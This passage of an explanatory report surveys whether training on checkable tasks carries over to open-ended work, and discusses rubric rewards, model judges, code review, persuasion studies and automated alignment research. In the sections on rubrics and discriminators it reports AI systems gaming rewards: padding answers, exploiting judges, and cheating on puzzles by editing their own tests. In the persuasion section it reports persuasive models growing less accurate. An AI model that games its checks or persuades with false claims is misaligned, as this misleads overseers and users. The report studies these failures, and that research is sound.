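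*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about mathematics. It compares mathematics, code, general reasoning and SQL, a language for querying databases, using mathematical guarantees about accuracy instead of plain scores. Practice in mathematics helped with the other three subjects, but practice in those subjects either didn't help with mathematics or made it worse. SQL was the most isolated subject. The two papers use different measures and may not use the same models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that "checkable" is too broad a category for predicting transfer. A program can check a database query as easily as a sum, but a loop that drifted toward SQL would probably improve less on other subjects than one that drifted toward mathematics.

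### Transfer from games

Self-play is a different test, because games have exact rules for winning but look nothing like an exam. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write two-player games for another model to learn from. One model designs a game, and two others each program it from the same description. If the two versions ever produce different winners, the system discards the game. Fixed code assigns the reward, so a badly written game can't corrupt the reward. The process produced 26 new games to add to three written by people.

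The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, first trained by imitating a much larger model playing these games against itself, and then by playing against a copy of itself. Li and colleagues tested it on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic, and tracking positions and states.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation on the three original games | 60.6 |
| Imitation on reasoning data without games | 60.8 |
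| Imitation on the full set of games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Games can teach something useful outside games, but 17.0 of the 19.4 points came from imitating a larger model and only 2.4 came from the student's own play. The score of 60.8 for data without games also suggests that a large part of the gain comes from seeing a stronger model reason about anything. And the curriculum wasn't quite self-generated, because other models wrote the games before training began.

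The success of imitation here doesn't necessarily conflict with the damage it did in the study by Huan and colleagues. In that study, imitation hurt mainly non-reasoning tasks and programming, and the *GameSmith* average doesn't cover conversation or instruction following. A loop could have the same side effects and still score well on these 13 benchmarks.

*Stratagem* (2026) addresses the concern that self-play teaches tricks specific to one game. It gives extra reward to play whose reasoning would also make sense outside the game, and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and code. This extra reward is harder to verify than the winner of a game because it depends on a judgment about how general the reasoning is. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also warns that self-play can produce brittle competence.

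The variety of games seems to help as well. With the same amount of training text, training on the full set of games gave scores 1.9 points higher than training on the three original games, and Li and colleagues found that transfer grew with the number of game families. If the same holds for mathematics and code, a proposer that keeps returning to one kind of problem loses some of the transfer that would have partly made up for its narrow choice of subject.

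## Do those gains carry over to open-ended work?

Training a model on mathematics improves its performance on some other tasks that have right answers and worsens it on others. The effect on judged tasks, such as planning a lesson or writing a letter, is harder to isolate, because most studies compare a model trained on mathematics using a verifier with one trained on conversation using a reward model. These models differ in both their prompts and their reward, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues changed the prompts and the reward one at a time.

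### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and used 5,000 prompts and the same training algorithm. The prompts came from three pools:

- competition mathematics problems
- web questions with reference answers, mostly in science and engineering
- chat requests with no reference answer, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong

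The reward model had no access to the reference answers. Yin and colleagues ran eight configurations: each of the two rewards on mathematics, each on web questions, the reward model on chat, and three half-and-half mixtures.

Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, measured open-ended skill. In both, a language model compares the trained model's response with one from a fixed opponent, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the trained model wins. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent and also corrects for response length. Arena-Hard uses an older version of GPT-4.

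| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, a gain about 45% as large as the 56.9 points from chat training. On Arena-Hard, mathematics training raised the score by 37.7 points, 71% as much as the 52.9 points from chat training.

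Transfer in the other direction was stronger on most tests. Chat training produced 93% of the gain from training with the verifier on MATH-500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. It also raised scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by almost as much as mathematics training did (23.8 points compared with 24.4).

MATH-500 is weak evidence here because it is probably contaminated. On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, which are harder and newer, chat training produced only 61% of the verifier's gain. That is between the two figures for transfer from mathematics to chat, so the asymmetry is less clear for difficult mathematics.

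Developers of other models have noticed the same effect. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training on human preferences improved mathematics and code scores even though the prompts included neither. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) offers the tentative explanation that such training helps a model use knowledge and skills it already has.

### What limits the gain from checkable tasks?

More training questions don't seem to increase the gains on open-ended work. General-Reasoner-4B, whose developers trained it with a verifier on about 230,000 questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, within a point of the scores from training on 5,000 mathematics problems. The comparison isn't exact, because General-Reasoner-4B's developers used their own training recipe.

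Changing only the reward doesn't help much either, at least in mathematics. Replacing the verifier with a reward model on the same problems raised the AlpacaEval score by only 4.4 points, and then replacing the problems with chat requests raised it by another 26.9. On web questions, the change of reward added 12.7 points. This is probably because two responses to a competition problem differ mainly in whether the answer is right, while responses to a broader question can also differ in what they explain and how clearly.

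A loop such as J-Zero grades every task with a reward model. If its proposer drifted toward mathematics, the solver would lose most of the reward model's benefit on open-ended tasks.

Mixing the prompts kept much of that benefit. If the effects of the two kinds of training were additive, a curriculum split evenly between mathematics and chat would score midway between pure mathematics and pure chat, at 45.6 on AlpacaEval and 71.8 on Arena-Hard. The actual scores were 46.5 and 76.3 with a verifier for the mathematics and a reward model for the chat. Using the reward model for both raised AlpacaEval to 54.0 and left Arena-Hard almost unchanged, but MATH-500 fell from 81.0 to 78.6. Under the same assumption, a curriculum that had drifted to 90% mathematics would score about 33 on AlpacaEval, though Yin and colleagues didn't test that mixture.

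Training on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts gave AlpacaEval scores of 34.8, 46.4 and 61.2, with no sign of levelling off. The MATH-500 score was already 76.4 with 1,000 prompts and rose by less than 3 points after that. The larger sets also received more training steps, which could explain the gains instead of the extra prompts. Either way, a loop that drifts toward mathematics may be adding practice where the returns diminish fastest.

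The order of training matters too. When training on mathematics with a verifier followed a full round of chat training, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although the Arena-Hard score barely changed. Training on web questions after chat instead left AlpacaEval at 60.4. The effect of drift late in training may therefore depend on which checkable subject the curriculum drifts toward.

### How much of the gain is learning to answer at all?

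A base model has learned only to predict text, so part of its improvement may come from learning to give a complete response and stop. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training with a verifier. An unfinished response will probably lose its comparison, regardless of the model's ability.

Yin and colleagues repeated the main runs on two other models. Here is the open-ended gain from mathematics with a verifier, as a share of the gain from chat training:

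| Starting model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% |

The Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, and mathematics training hardly changed its open-ended scores. This fits the idea that the Qwen models were mostly learning to answer. But Llama gained only 3.2 points on MATH-500, so it had little improvement to carry over, and it also comes from a different model family.

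*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test because it reports scores at each stage of training for a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters. One stage applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks, after the model had learned from a small set of worked examples. During that stage, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 59.0 to 74.0. Its AlpacaEval score rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

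Later stages added general writing examples and rewards from preference models, and the finished model scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval and 92.3 on Arena-Hard. The reasoning stage therefore accounts for about 15% of the rise on AlpacaEval and none of the rise on Arena-Hard. The later stages also included more reasoning data, so this isn't a clean comparison of mathematics with chat, but the result resembles the Llama result more than the Qwen ones.

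This difference affects how much harm drift does. In the previous section's simple model, raising the share of checkable tasks from 50% to 90% cuts the open-ended gain by 30% if the transfer is 45%, and by 59% if it is 15%. Drift could do more damage to a loop that starts from a finished assistant than to one that starts from a base model, as Absolute Zero and R-Zero usually do.

Guo and colleagues used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead the model to exploit the reward model. They also say that reliable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing. More chat training is therefore not a simple fix for drift, even if it improves the scores.

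### Does the grader share the reward model's taste?

A language model assigned all the open-ended scores above, and chat training rewarded responses that another model preferred. If both models favor long, confident and neatly formatted responses, chat training could raise the scores without improving the advice or writing. Responses were longer after chat training, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval, compared with 434 to 440 after training with a verifier.

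In one of several checks, Yin and colleagues used a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting. Chat training scored 77.0, and training on mathematics with a verifier scored 62.8. This 14.2-point gap is nearly as large as the original 15.2-point gap, so length and formatting explain little of the difference.

A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded three of the trained models. It ranked chat training first on both benchmarks, but the lead over mathematics shrank from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The size of the advantage evidently depends on the judge. The base model wasn't among the three, so the 45% and 71% can't be recalculated with Gemini's scores.

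Two smaller reward models gave similar results, with AlpacaEval scores of about 54 and Arena-Hard scores slightly above the original. But all three reward models were trained on the same preference data, so this check can't detect a bias that comes from the data.

Two language models can also agree because they share a bias. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf judges systematically underrate expert human writing relative to fluent prose by models, and that model-generated rubrics (lists of criteria) didn't remove the problem. Such a bias could make partial transfer look weaker than it is. For example, if 10 points of the AlpacaEval gain from chat training reflected only a shared taste, and none of the gain from mathematics did, the share from mathematics would rise from 45% to 55%. If the bias inflated both gains, neither kind of training improved quality as much as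 the scores suggest.

The benchmarks test one response to one request, so they can't show whether a model would notice halfway through a long project that it was answering the wrong question. The models in these experiments also answered without thinking at length first.

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models that do think before answering. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and trained on about 7,500 real user requests, with a reward model scoring the final response. In tests again graded by language models, they beat several well-known mathematics models of similar size by 10 to 25 points on average across chat and creative writing. The two groups differ in more than their reward, since some of the mathematics models learned partly by imitation. But the result suggests that longer thinking doesn't by itself make mathematical skill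 useful for writing.

### What happens when people do the grading?

Human grading would avoid preferences shared among models, but few studies use it, and those that do tend to address other topics. *RLMR* (2025) tested rewards for creative writing. Training on a writing reward model alone raised a quality score only from 6.14 to 6.35, while accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. On a harder test of complex instructions, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 68.4%.

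*RLMR* combined the writing reward with a check on whether the text met the stated constraints. People rated 200 samples and found the combined version more satisfactory than the version that used only the writing reward, both for following instructions and for content. So a verifier can improve writing when it checks part of the writing task. The study doesn't show that practice at mathematics would also improve writing. It also shows a drawback of preference training that someone looking only at the strong results on MATH-500 and HumanEval would miss.

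Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people graded a model's forecasts or practical advice before and after it was trained on mathematics or code. Forecasts would be easier to study than advice, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right but not how rejected advice would have turned out.

### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Programming offers evidence about expert judgment because the same work can be both tested automatically and reviewed by a person. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two kinds of assessment using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. In the benchmark, an AI agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, maintainers decide whether to merge the patch into the main code, and they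 also care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the project.

METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure to adjust for how variable the reviews were. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

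After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower on average under human review than under the automated tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected some of these patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke different code or didn't fix the problem, which the tests had missed.

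The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. Even when METR counted every patch more than 80% of the way there as a success, the models' scores were about half their test scores, so objections to nearly finished patches can't explain most of the gap.

The models may still be capable of writing acceptable patches. They had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better. The models' developers also don't disclose the full training mix, so the gap can't show what training on tests alone would produce.

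If a loop rewards only passing tests, two patches that pass receive the same reward, even if a maintainer would merge one and send the other back. The reward therefore doesn't train the solver to produce the patch the maintainer would merge. Any improvement in the readability of its code must come from transfer or from habits it had before training.

Merge rates rose from older models to newer ones, which suggests that the two kinds of skill improve together to some extent. They rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap might not be widening.

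Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real software changes sometimes do this because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular solution. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one. Training on overly strict tests would teach the solver to guess the original programmer's choices, which is a different skill from writing good code.

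### Is persuasion an exception?

AI systems are already more persuasive than experts in some settings, although persuasion seems like an open-ended skill that should lag behind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people discussed an issue by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

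The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than that. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

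These were general-purpose models, given instructions on how to persuade but not trained for these experiments. The result therefore counts against a simple claim that AI systems become good only at mathematics and code. It is unclear how strongly the result supports transfer from checkable tasks, because the developers also train such models on human preferences and large amounts of human argument.

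Much of the AI systems' advantage over the debaters came from speed and volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, they performed the same as champion debaters who had received about eight hours of extra coaching. That is still impressive, but it doesn't show that the AI systems argued better than the coached debaters.

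Persuasion is also easier to measure than most judged tasks. A survey can record whether an argument changed someone's mind, and a charity can count donations, even though people may disagree about whether the argument was fair. By Karpathy's test, which requires only an automatic score, a model can practise persuasion. Finding people to talk to is slow, but a reward model can take their place.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, they used it to choose the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 options. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points on average for two open-source models. The methods in their study that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.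 The UK AI Security Institute, where some of the researchers work, doesn't allow the release of most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could be used to train persuasive models.

Persuasion is therefore a poor test of whether skill carries over to work that nobody can measure. It fits Christiano's argument better, since he expected trial and error to work better for persuading people than for helping them find the truth. In the 2026 experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely detect falsehoods. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had made things up.

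The AI systems' effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later. A loop that measured opinion only at the end of each conversation would miss this decline. Asking people how much they had learned wouldn't fix the accuracy problem either, because false claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as true claims were.

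## Can open-ended tasks be given checks of their own?

Designers can change whether a task is checkable, as Wei's example of the answer key shows, though the argument so far has treated this as fixed. If something similar works for essays and advice, a self-generated curriculum would be less likely to drift away from them.

Researchers have tried four main methods: rubrics, multiple-choice questions, rules taken from a good answer, and a model trained to recognise human writing. To compare them, suppose a proposer asks the solver to criticise the design of this invented study. A hospital offers its nurses a sleep app. Of the 200 who sign up, 80 stop using it within three months. The other 120 report sleeping better than nurses who never signed up, and the study concludes that the app improves sleep.

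A good criticism would explain that nurses who volunteer for a sleep app may differ from those who don't, and that many of the 80 who stopped using it were probably nurses it had failed to help. It would say how far these problems undermine the conclusion, without inventing others, and propose a better design, such as assigning the app at random and counting everyone, including those who stop.

### Grading against a rubric

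A rubric is a list of criteria written for one task. In the standard version, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a model judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of them all. A rubric for the sleep study might have five criteria:

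1. The response says that the nurses chose whether to join.
2. It says that the results leave out the 80 who stopped.
3. It says that the nurses reported their own sleep.
4. It suggests random assignment.
5. It doesn't claim a flaw that the study doesn't have.

With equal weights, a response that explains only the first two problems, but explains them well and invents nothing, scores 0.6. A response that briefly mentions all four points but wrongly claims that the study has no comparison group scores 0.8. The rubric gives the judge five narrow questions instead of one broad one, but it doesn't reward a solver for working out which flaw matters most unless someone adds a criterion for that.

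A model can also write the rubrics itself. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) starts a proposer, a solver and a judge as copies of one model and keeps the judge frozen. The proposer reads a Wikipedia page, searches for related material, and writes a task of a specified type, such as a plan or a summary. The judge checks that the task fits the page and writes a rubric from it. The solver never sees the page, so it has to search for what it needs.

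After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8, compared with 33.4 when the same model was trained on about 9,000 curated prompts. Two other models gained 5.4 and 7.8 points. The designers choose the task types, so these results don't show what the proposer would write if it could choose them itself.

Kwan and colleagues had to block two ways of gaming the reward. The proposer wrote generic tasks unrelated to the page when the judge did not check them. The judge also tended to give longer answers higher scores, so the solver's answers kept growing unless there was a penalty for length.

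The reward for SCOPE's proposer has the same shape as R-Zero's and is highest when the solver's average rubric score is one half. But the average can also be one half when every answer meets the same half of the criteria. The proposer would then get its full reward for a task from which the solver can learn little, because its answers barely differ.

In a related system, POP, one model also writes the tasks and rubrics and grades the responses, using text from a large collection. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) train the model to prefer its highest-scoring response to each task over its lowest-scoring one. They discard pairs in which the two responses differ in length by more than 100 words. Their gains were smaller, ranging from 0.8 to 4.9 points on tests of health advice, creative writing and instruction following.

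Both systems give the judge a document that the solver lacks, which makes grading easier than answering. This works well when the document contains the answer. With a report of the sleep study, the judge could confirm that 80 nurses stopped using the app, but the report might not explain why that matters. To assess an explanation, the judge would need a published critique of the study or its own understanding of research design. Kwan and colleagues found that their system was limited more by the quality of the rubrics than by the judge's ability to apply them.

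### Do rubrics make judges less biased?

A rubric can make a judge much less likely to be misled by presentation. In Yu and colleagues' 150-example test of judge bias, a rubric raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average accuracy from 0.36 to 0.75, and its accuracy on the 50 examples about formatting from 0.28 to 0.74.

Without the rubric, the judge's accuracy was 0.36, which is worse than guessing. It usually picked the wrong response, so training a solver on its verdicts would steer the solver toward worse responses.

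With only 50 examples, an accuracy of 0.74 has a standard error of about 6 points, so most differences between judges with rubrics could be due to chance. DeepSeek's improvement is too large for that. But GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.52 on formatting even with a rubric, so a rubric doesn't make every judge accurate.

The test also measures bias, not the ability to recognise quality. A judge could ignore the length and tone of two criticisms of the sleep study and still not know which one identifies the more serious flaw. No solver trained against these judges, so the results don't show whether the judges would withstand a model learning to exploit them.

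### Turning a prompt into multiple choice

Another approach is to have the solver choose between two finished responses. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, take about 20,000 prompts from existing datasets that already label one response as better than another. They show the solver the two responses in random order. The solver reasons about which is better and answers A or B, and a program compares the letter with the dataset's label.

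For the sleep study, one option might be an explanation of the problem with the 80 missing nurses and the other a complaint about the lack of a comparison group. The solver earns its reward by recognising the better criticism. Writing at length or sounding confident doesn't help, because only the letter it chooses is scored.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether practice at choosing also improves writing. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 across seven open-ended benchmarks after this training, compared with 37.47 after training with a reward model. Nearly half of that 3.29-point gain came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41. The two runs also used different prompts, and when the prompts were the same, the gain was 1.75 points. For a model that doesn't reason at length before answering, the method added only 0.50 points.

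The labels alone don't explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model directly to prefer the better response in each pair, which raised its average only from 32.66 to 33.77. The model seems to have learned something more from practice at comparing responses.

The method still depends on judgment, because someone or something had to compare the responses to produce the preference labels. It also never rewards a complete piece of writing. When the model trained only on multiple-choice questions, its responses became very short, so Zhang and colleagues kept a reward model for a small share of the prompts.

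A self-generated curriculum would need a steady supply of pairs in which one response is known to be better. A proposer could make these pairs by damaging good criticisms, for instance by deleting the point about the 80 nurses. The solver would then practice spotting only the kinds of damage the proposer can produce.

### Taking rules from a good answer

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, turn good answers into rules that a program can check. Their method, RLVRR, has five steps:

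1. A language model reads a reference answer and lists the key points that a response should cover.
2. For each point, it picks out keywords from the reference.
3. During training, a program finds the keywords in the solver's response and compares their order with the order in the reference.
4. Short Python functions, also written by a language model, check the response's length, formatting and other measurable features of style.
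5. The reward is the average of the scores for content and style.

The content score for each key point is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, divided by the number of keywords in whichever text has more. If the keywords for one point about the sleep study are "volunteers", "motivated" and "randomise", a response with all three in that order scores 1. Repeating them until there are seven matches lowers the score to 3/7.

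Jiang and colleagues found that this penalty for repetition and disorder was essential. RLVRR brought a 3-billion-parameter base model to an average of 31.1 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 28.8 for a reward model and 28.3 for a judge with a checklist. When they replaced the content score with a count of the keywords present, the model padded its responses and the average fell to 17.8, slightly worse than the 18.1 it reached with no content score.

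The method rewards a response for covering the same points as a reference answer in similar words, even if what it says is wrong. The sentence "The volunteers were motivated, so there was no need to randomise" would get full marks for its key point. A response could earn nothing for making the point correctly in different words, such as by saying that people who download a sleep app are already trying to fix their sleep. Jiang and colleagues reduce this second problem by using three reference answers and taking the best match for each key point, but a valid objection that is in none of the three still earns no credit.

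The method may still help with drift, because it can include open-ended tasks in the same training run as mathematics without loading a reward model. In one small model, training on 10,000 mathematics problems gave average scores of 51.9 in mathematics and 22.6 on open-ended tasks. Replacing half of the problems with open-ended tasks left the mathematics average unchanged and raised the open-ended average to 30.7.

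### Adding a model that recognises human writing

A list of rules will miss some of what makes human writing good. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminator to try to capture more of it. The discriminator is a second model that learns to tell human responses from the solver's. The reward is the verifier's score (0 or 1) multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that a person wrote the response, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks.

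The discriminator keeps training alongside the solver. If a feature appears in a share h of human responses and a share m of the solver's, an ideal discriminator that saw only that feature would give a probability of h/(h + m) that a response containing it was human. For example, about 10% of the human stories in the paper have an ominous tone. If half of the solver's stories did too, an ominous story would get 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If the solver used that tone as often as people do, the probability would rise to 0.5. This discourages the solver from overusing features that the verifier favors.

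When Damani and colleagues trained a model only to write stories that a model judge preferred to human ones, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone. Training with the discriminator raised the model's win rate from 2% to 22%, slightly less than training without it, but the stories were more varied and closer to human ones. The "verifier" in this experiment was a language model, so the method still needs a judge when no program can do the checking.

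In bug fixing, where tests were available, the discriminator method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept edits about as small as human ones. Training on the tests alone taught the model to rewrite whole functions. Keeping edits small addresses one complaint a software maintainer might have about a patch that passes its tests.

The method also worked on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could edit its own tests. With a reward for passing those tests and no discriminator, the model cheated on more than 96% of the puzzles. With the discriminator, it cheated on about 1%, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the example solutions contained cheats.

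A designer using this method on the sleep study would first need something to verify, such as whether a response mentions the 80 missing nurses. The discriminator could then reward responses that resemble those of experienced reviewers in focus and tone. It wouldn't check whether a response's other criticisms were correct, and it might penalise a sound objection that few human reviewers would think of. When Damani and colleagues trained on the discriminator's score alone, bug-fixing accuracy didn't improve.

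When the discriminator saw full stories, it relied heavily on length and made training unstable, so the researchers gave it summaries of plot, style and tone instead. The standard comes from human writing, but the designer still chooses which features of that writing count.

### Does the drift move inside the task?

These methods can bring open-ended tasks into a curriculum, but the solver may then drift toward the parts of each task that can be listed as criteria. A count of subjects wouldn't show this drift. The evidence for it is strongest for rubrics.

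Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether a claim is true or whether the response avoids something undesirable. They point out that it is much easier to list the facts a response should contain than all the ways it could mislead someone. The rubric for the sleep study has the same imbalance, with four criteria for things to include and one for errors to avoid.

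After a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on medical and science questions, the share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. In the medical run with a strong training judge, three leading models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, judges from the same group chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On scales of 1 to 7, the trained model's score rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

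A weak judge adds another problem by accepting responses that don't meet the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models check criteria that the trained model had begun to pass. With a weak training judge in medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

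*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine but attributes it to the way the reward adds up the criteria. It measured coverage, which is the score on the detailed criteria for each question, the kind that training rewards. It also measured appropriateness, which is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

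Before training began, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A solver can therefore make up for missing the main point by mentioning several minor ones.

The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. If criteria 1, 2 and 5 for the sleep study form one group and criteria 3 and 4 another, the response that explains two problems well still scores 0.6. The one that mentions everything but invents a flaw falls from 0.8 to 0.4, because the invented flaw means it gets no credit for the first group.

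Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, which recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that can void it, reached 36.8 and raised coverage to 35.0. Making answers 42% shorter left appropriateness at 27.1. Summing the criteria therefore causes part of the loss, but most of the loss remains after the fix, so Mahmoud and colleagues could still be right that rubrics leave too much out.

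Other remedies have the same limitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the solver never trains against quite the same rubric twice. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that judges can give high scores to responses that merely claim to be correct, and requires the judge to quote supporting text. Both methods make a rubric harder to exploit but can't reward a quality that the rubric doesn't mention. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

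### Where the scores rise together

The damage isn't universal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports on the same kind of training in four domains. Two judges also compared the trained and untrained models without a rubric.

| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
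| Science | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

On writing tasks, every measure improved. The paper doesn't establish why, but suggests that the model may have worked new material into its text instead of adding it at the end. Even in medicine, higher coverage doesn't have to mean lower appropriateness. A model trained to imitate good answers to similar questions scored about 35 on coverage and 66.3 on appropriateness, although someone had to supply the answers it imitated.

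Kwan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both report that self-play raised scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with detailed rubrics. But the HealthBench score is the coverage measure described above, which can rise while appropriateness falls. SCOPE's penalty for long answers may not prevent this, since shorter answers helped little in the medical experiment.

All of these comparisons rely on model judges, even where physicians wrote the criteria. Nobody seems to have published a training run that tracked people's ratings alongside rubric scores. The human raters in *RLMR* compared finished models for creative writing, so their ratings can't show when a rubric stops being a good guide during training. The leading models that Mahmoud and colleagues used agree with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another. This agreement is weaker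 evidence that the models' overall preferences are reliable, and in science the two judges in the table reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Comparing the training judge with a stronger one, as *Rubric Dropout* does, would not detect this kind of drift if both use the same rubric. A developer would need criteria kept out of the training loop, or people who compare whole responses without a rubric. The developer would also have to check early, because in a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps.

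## Why would this matter for automated alignment research?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to establish whether a particular system will. A leading plan is to hand much of this work to AI agents. Jan Leike, then co-lead of OpenAI's alignment effort, described an early version in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). His team would train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, he said he was optimistic partly because judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research.

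Drift toward checkable tasks would matter much less for automated alignment research if people could check everything the agents produced. But some research tasks resemble funding decisions, which are harder to check than sums.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike calls the two ends of this range crisp and fuzzy. A crisp task, such as running an experiment or proving a lemma, has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether the result is right. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

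Suppose an agent is testing whether a model conceals what it knows. The agent writes the code, asks the model 10,000 questions and counts the answers that contradict each other. A second researcher can confirm this work by rerunning the code. Someone then has to decide whether the contradictions show concealment or only confusion, whether the questions resemble situations in which concealment would be dangerous, and whether the project deserves another month. Eventually someone has to combine the result with dozens of others to judge whether the model is safe to release.

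Experts disagree even about narrow versions of these questions. In TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, the task is to pick the better of two proposals for safety experiments. Its designers looked for cases on which people agree, yet they estimate that researchers match the labels on its 92 pairs only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Three separate predictions

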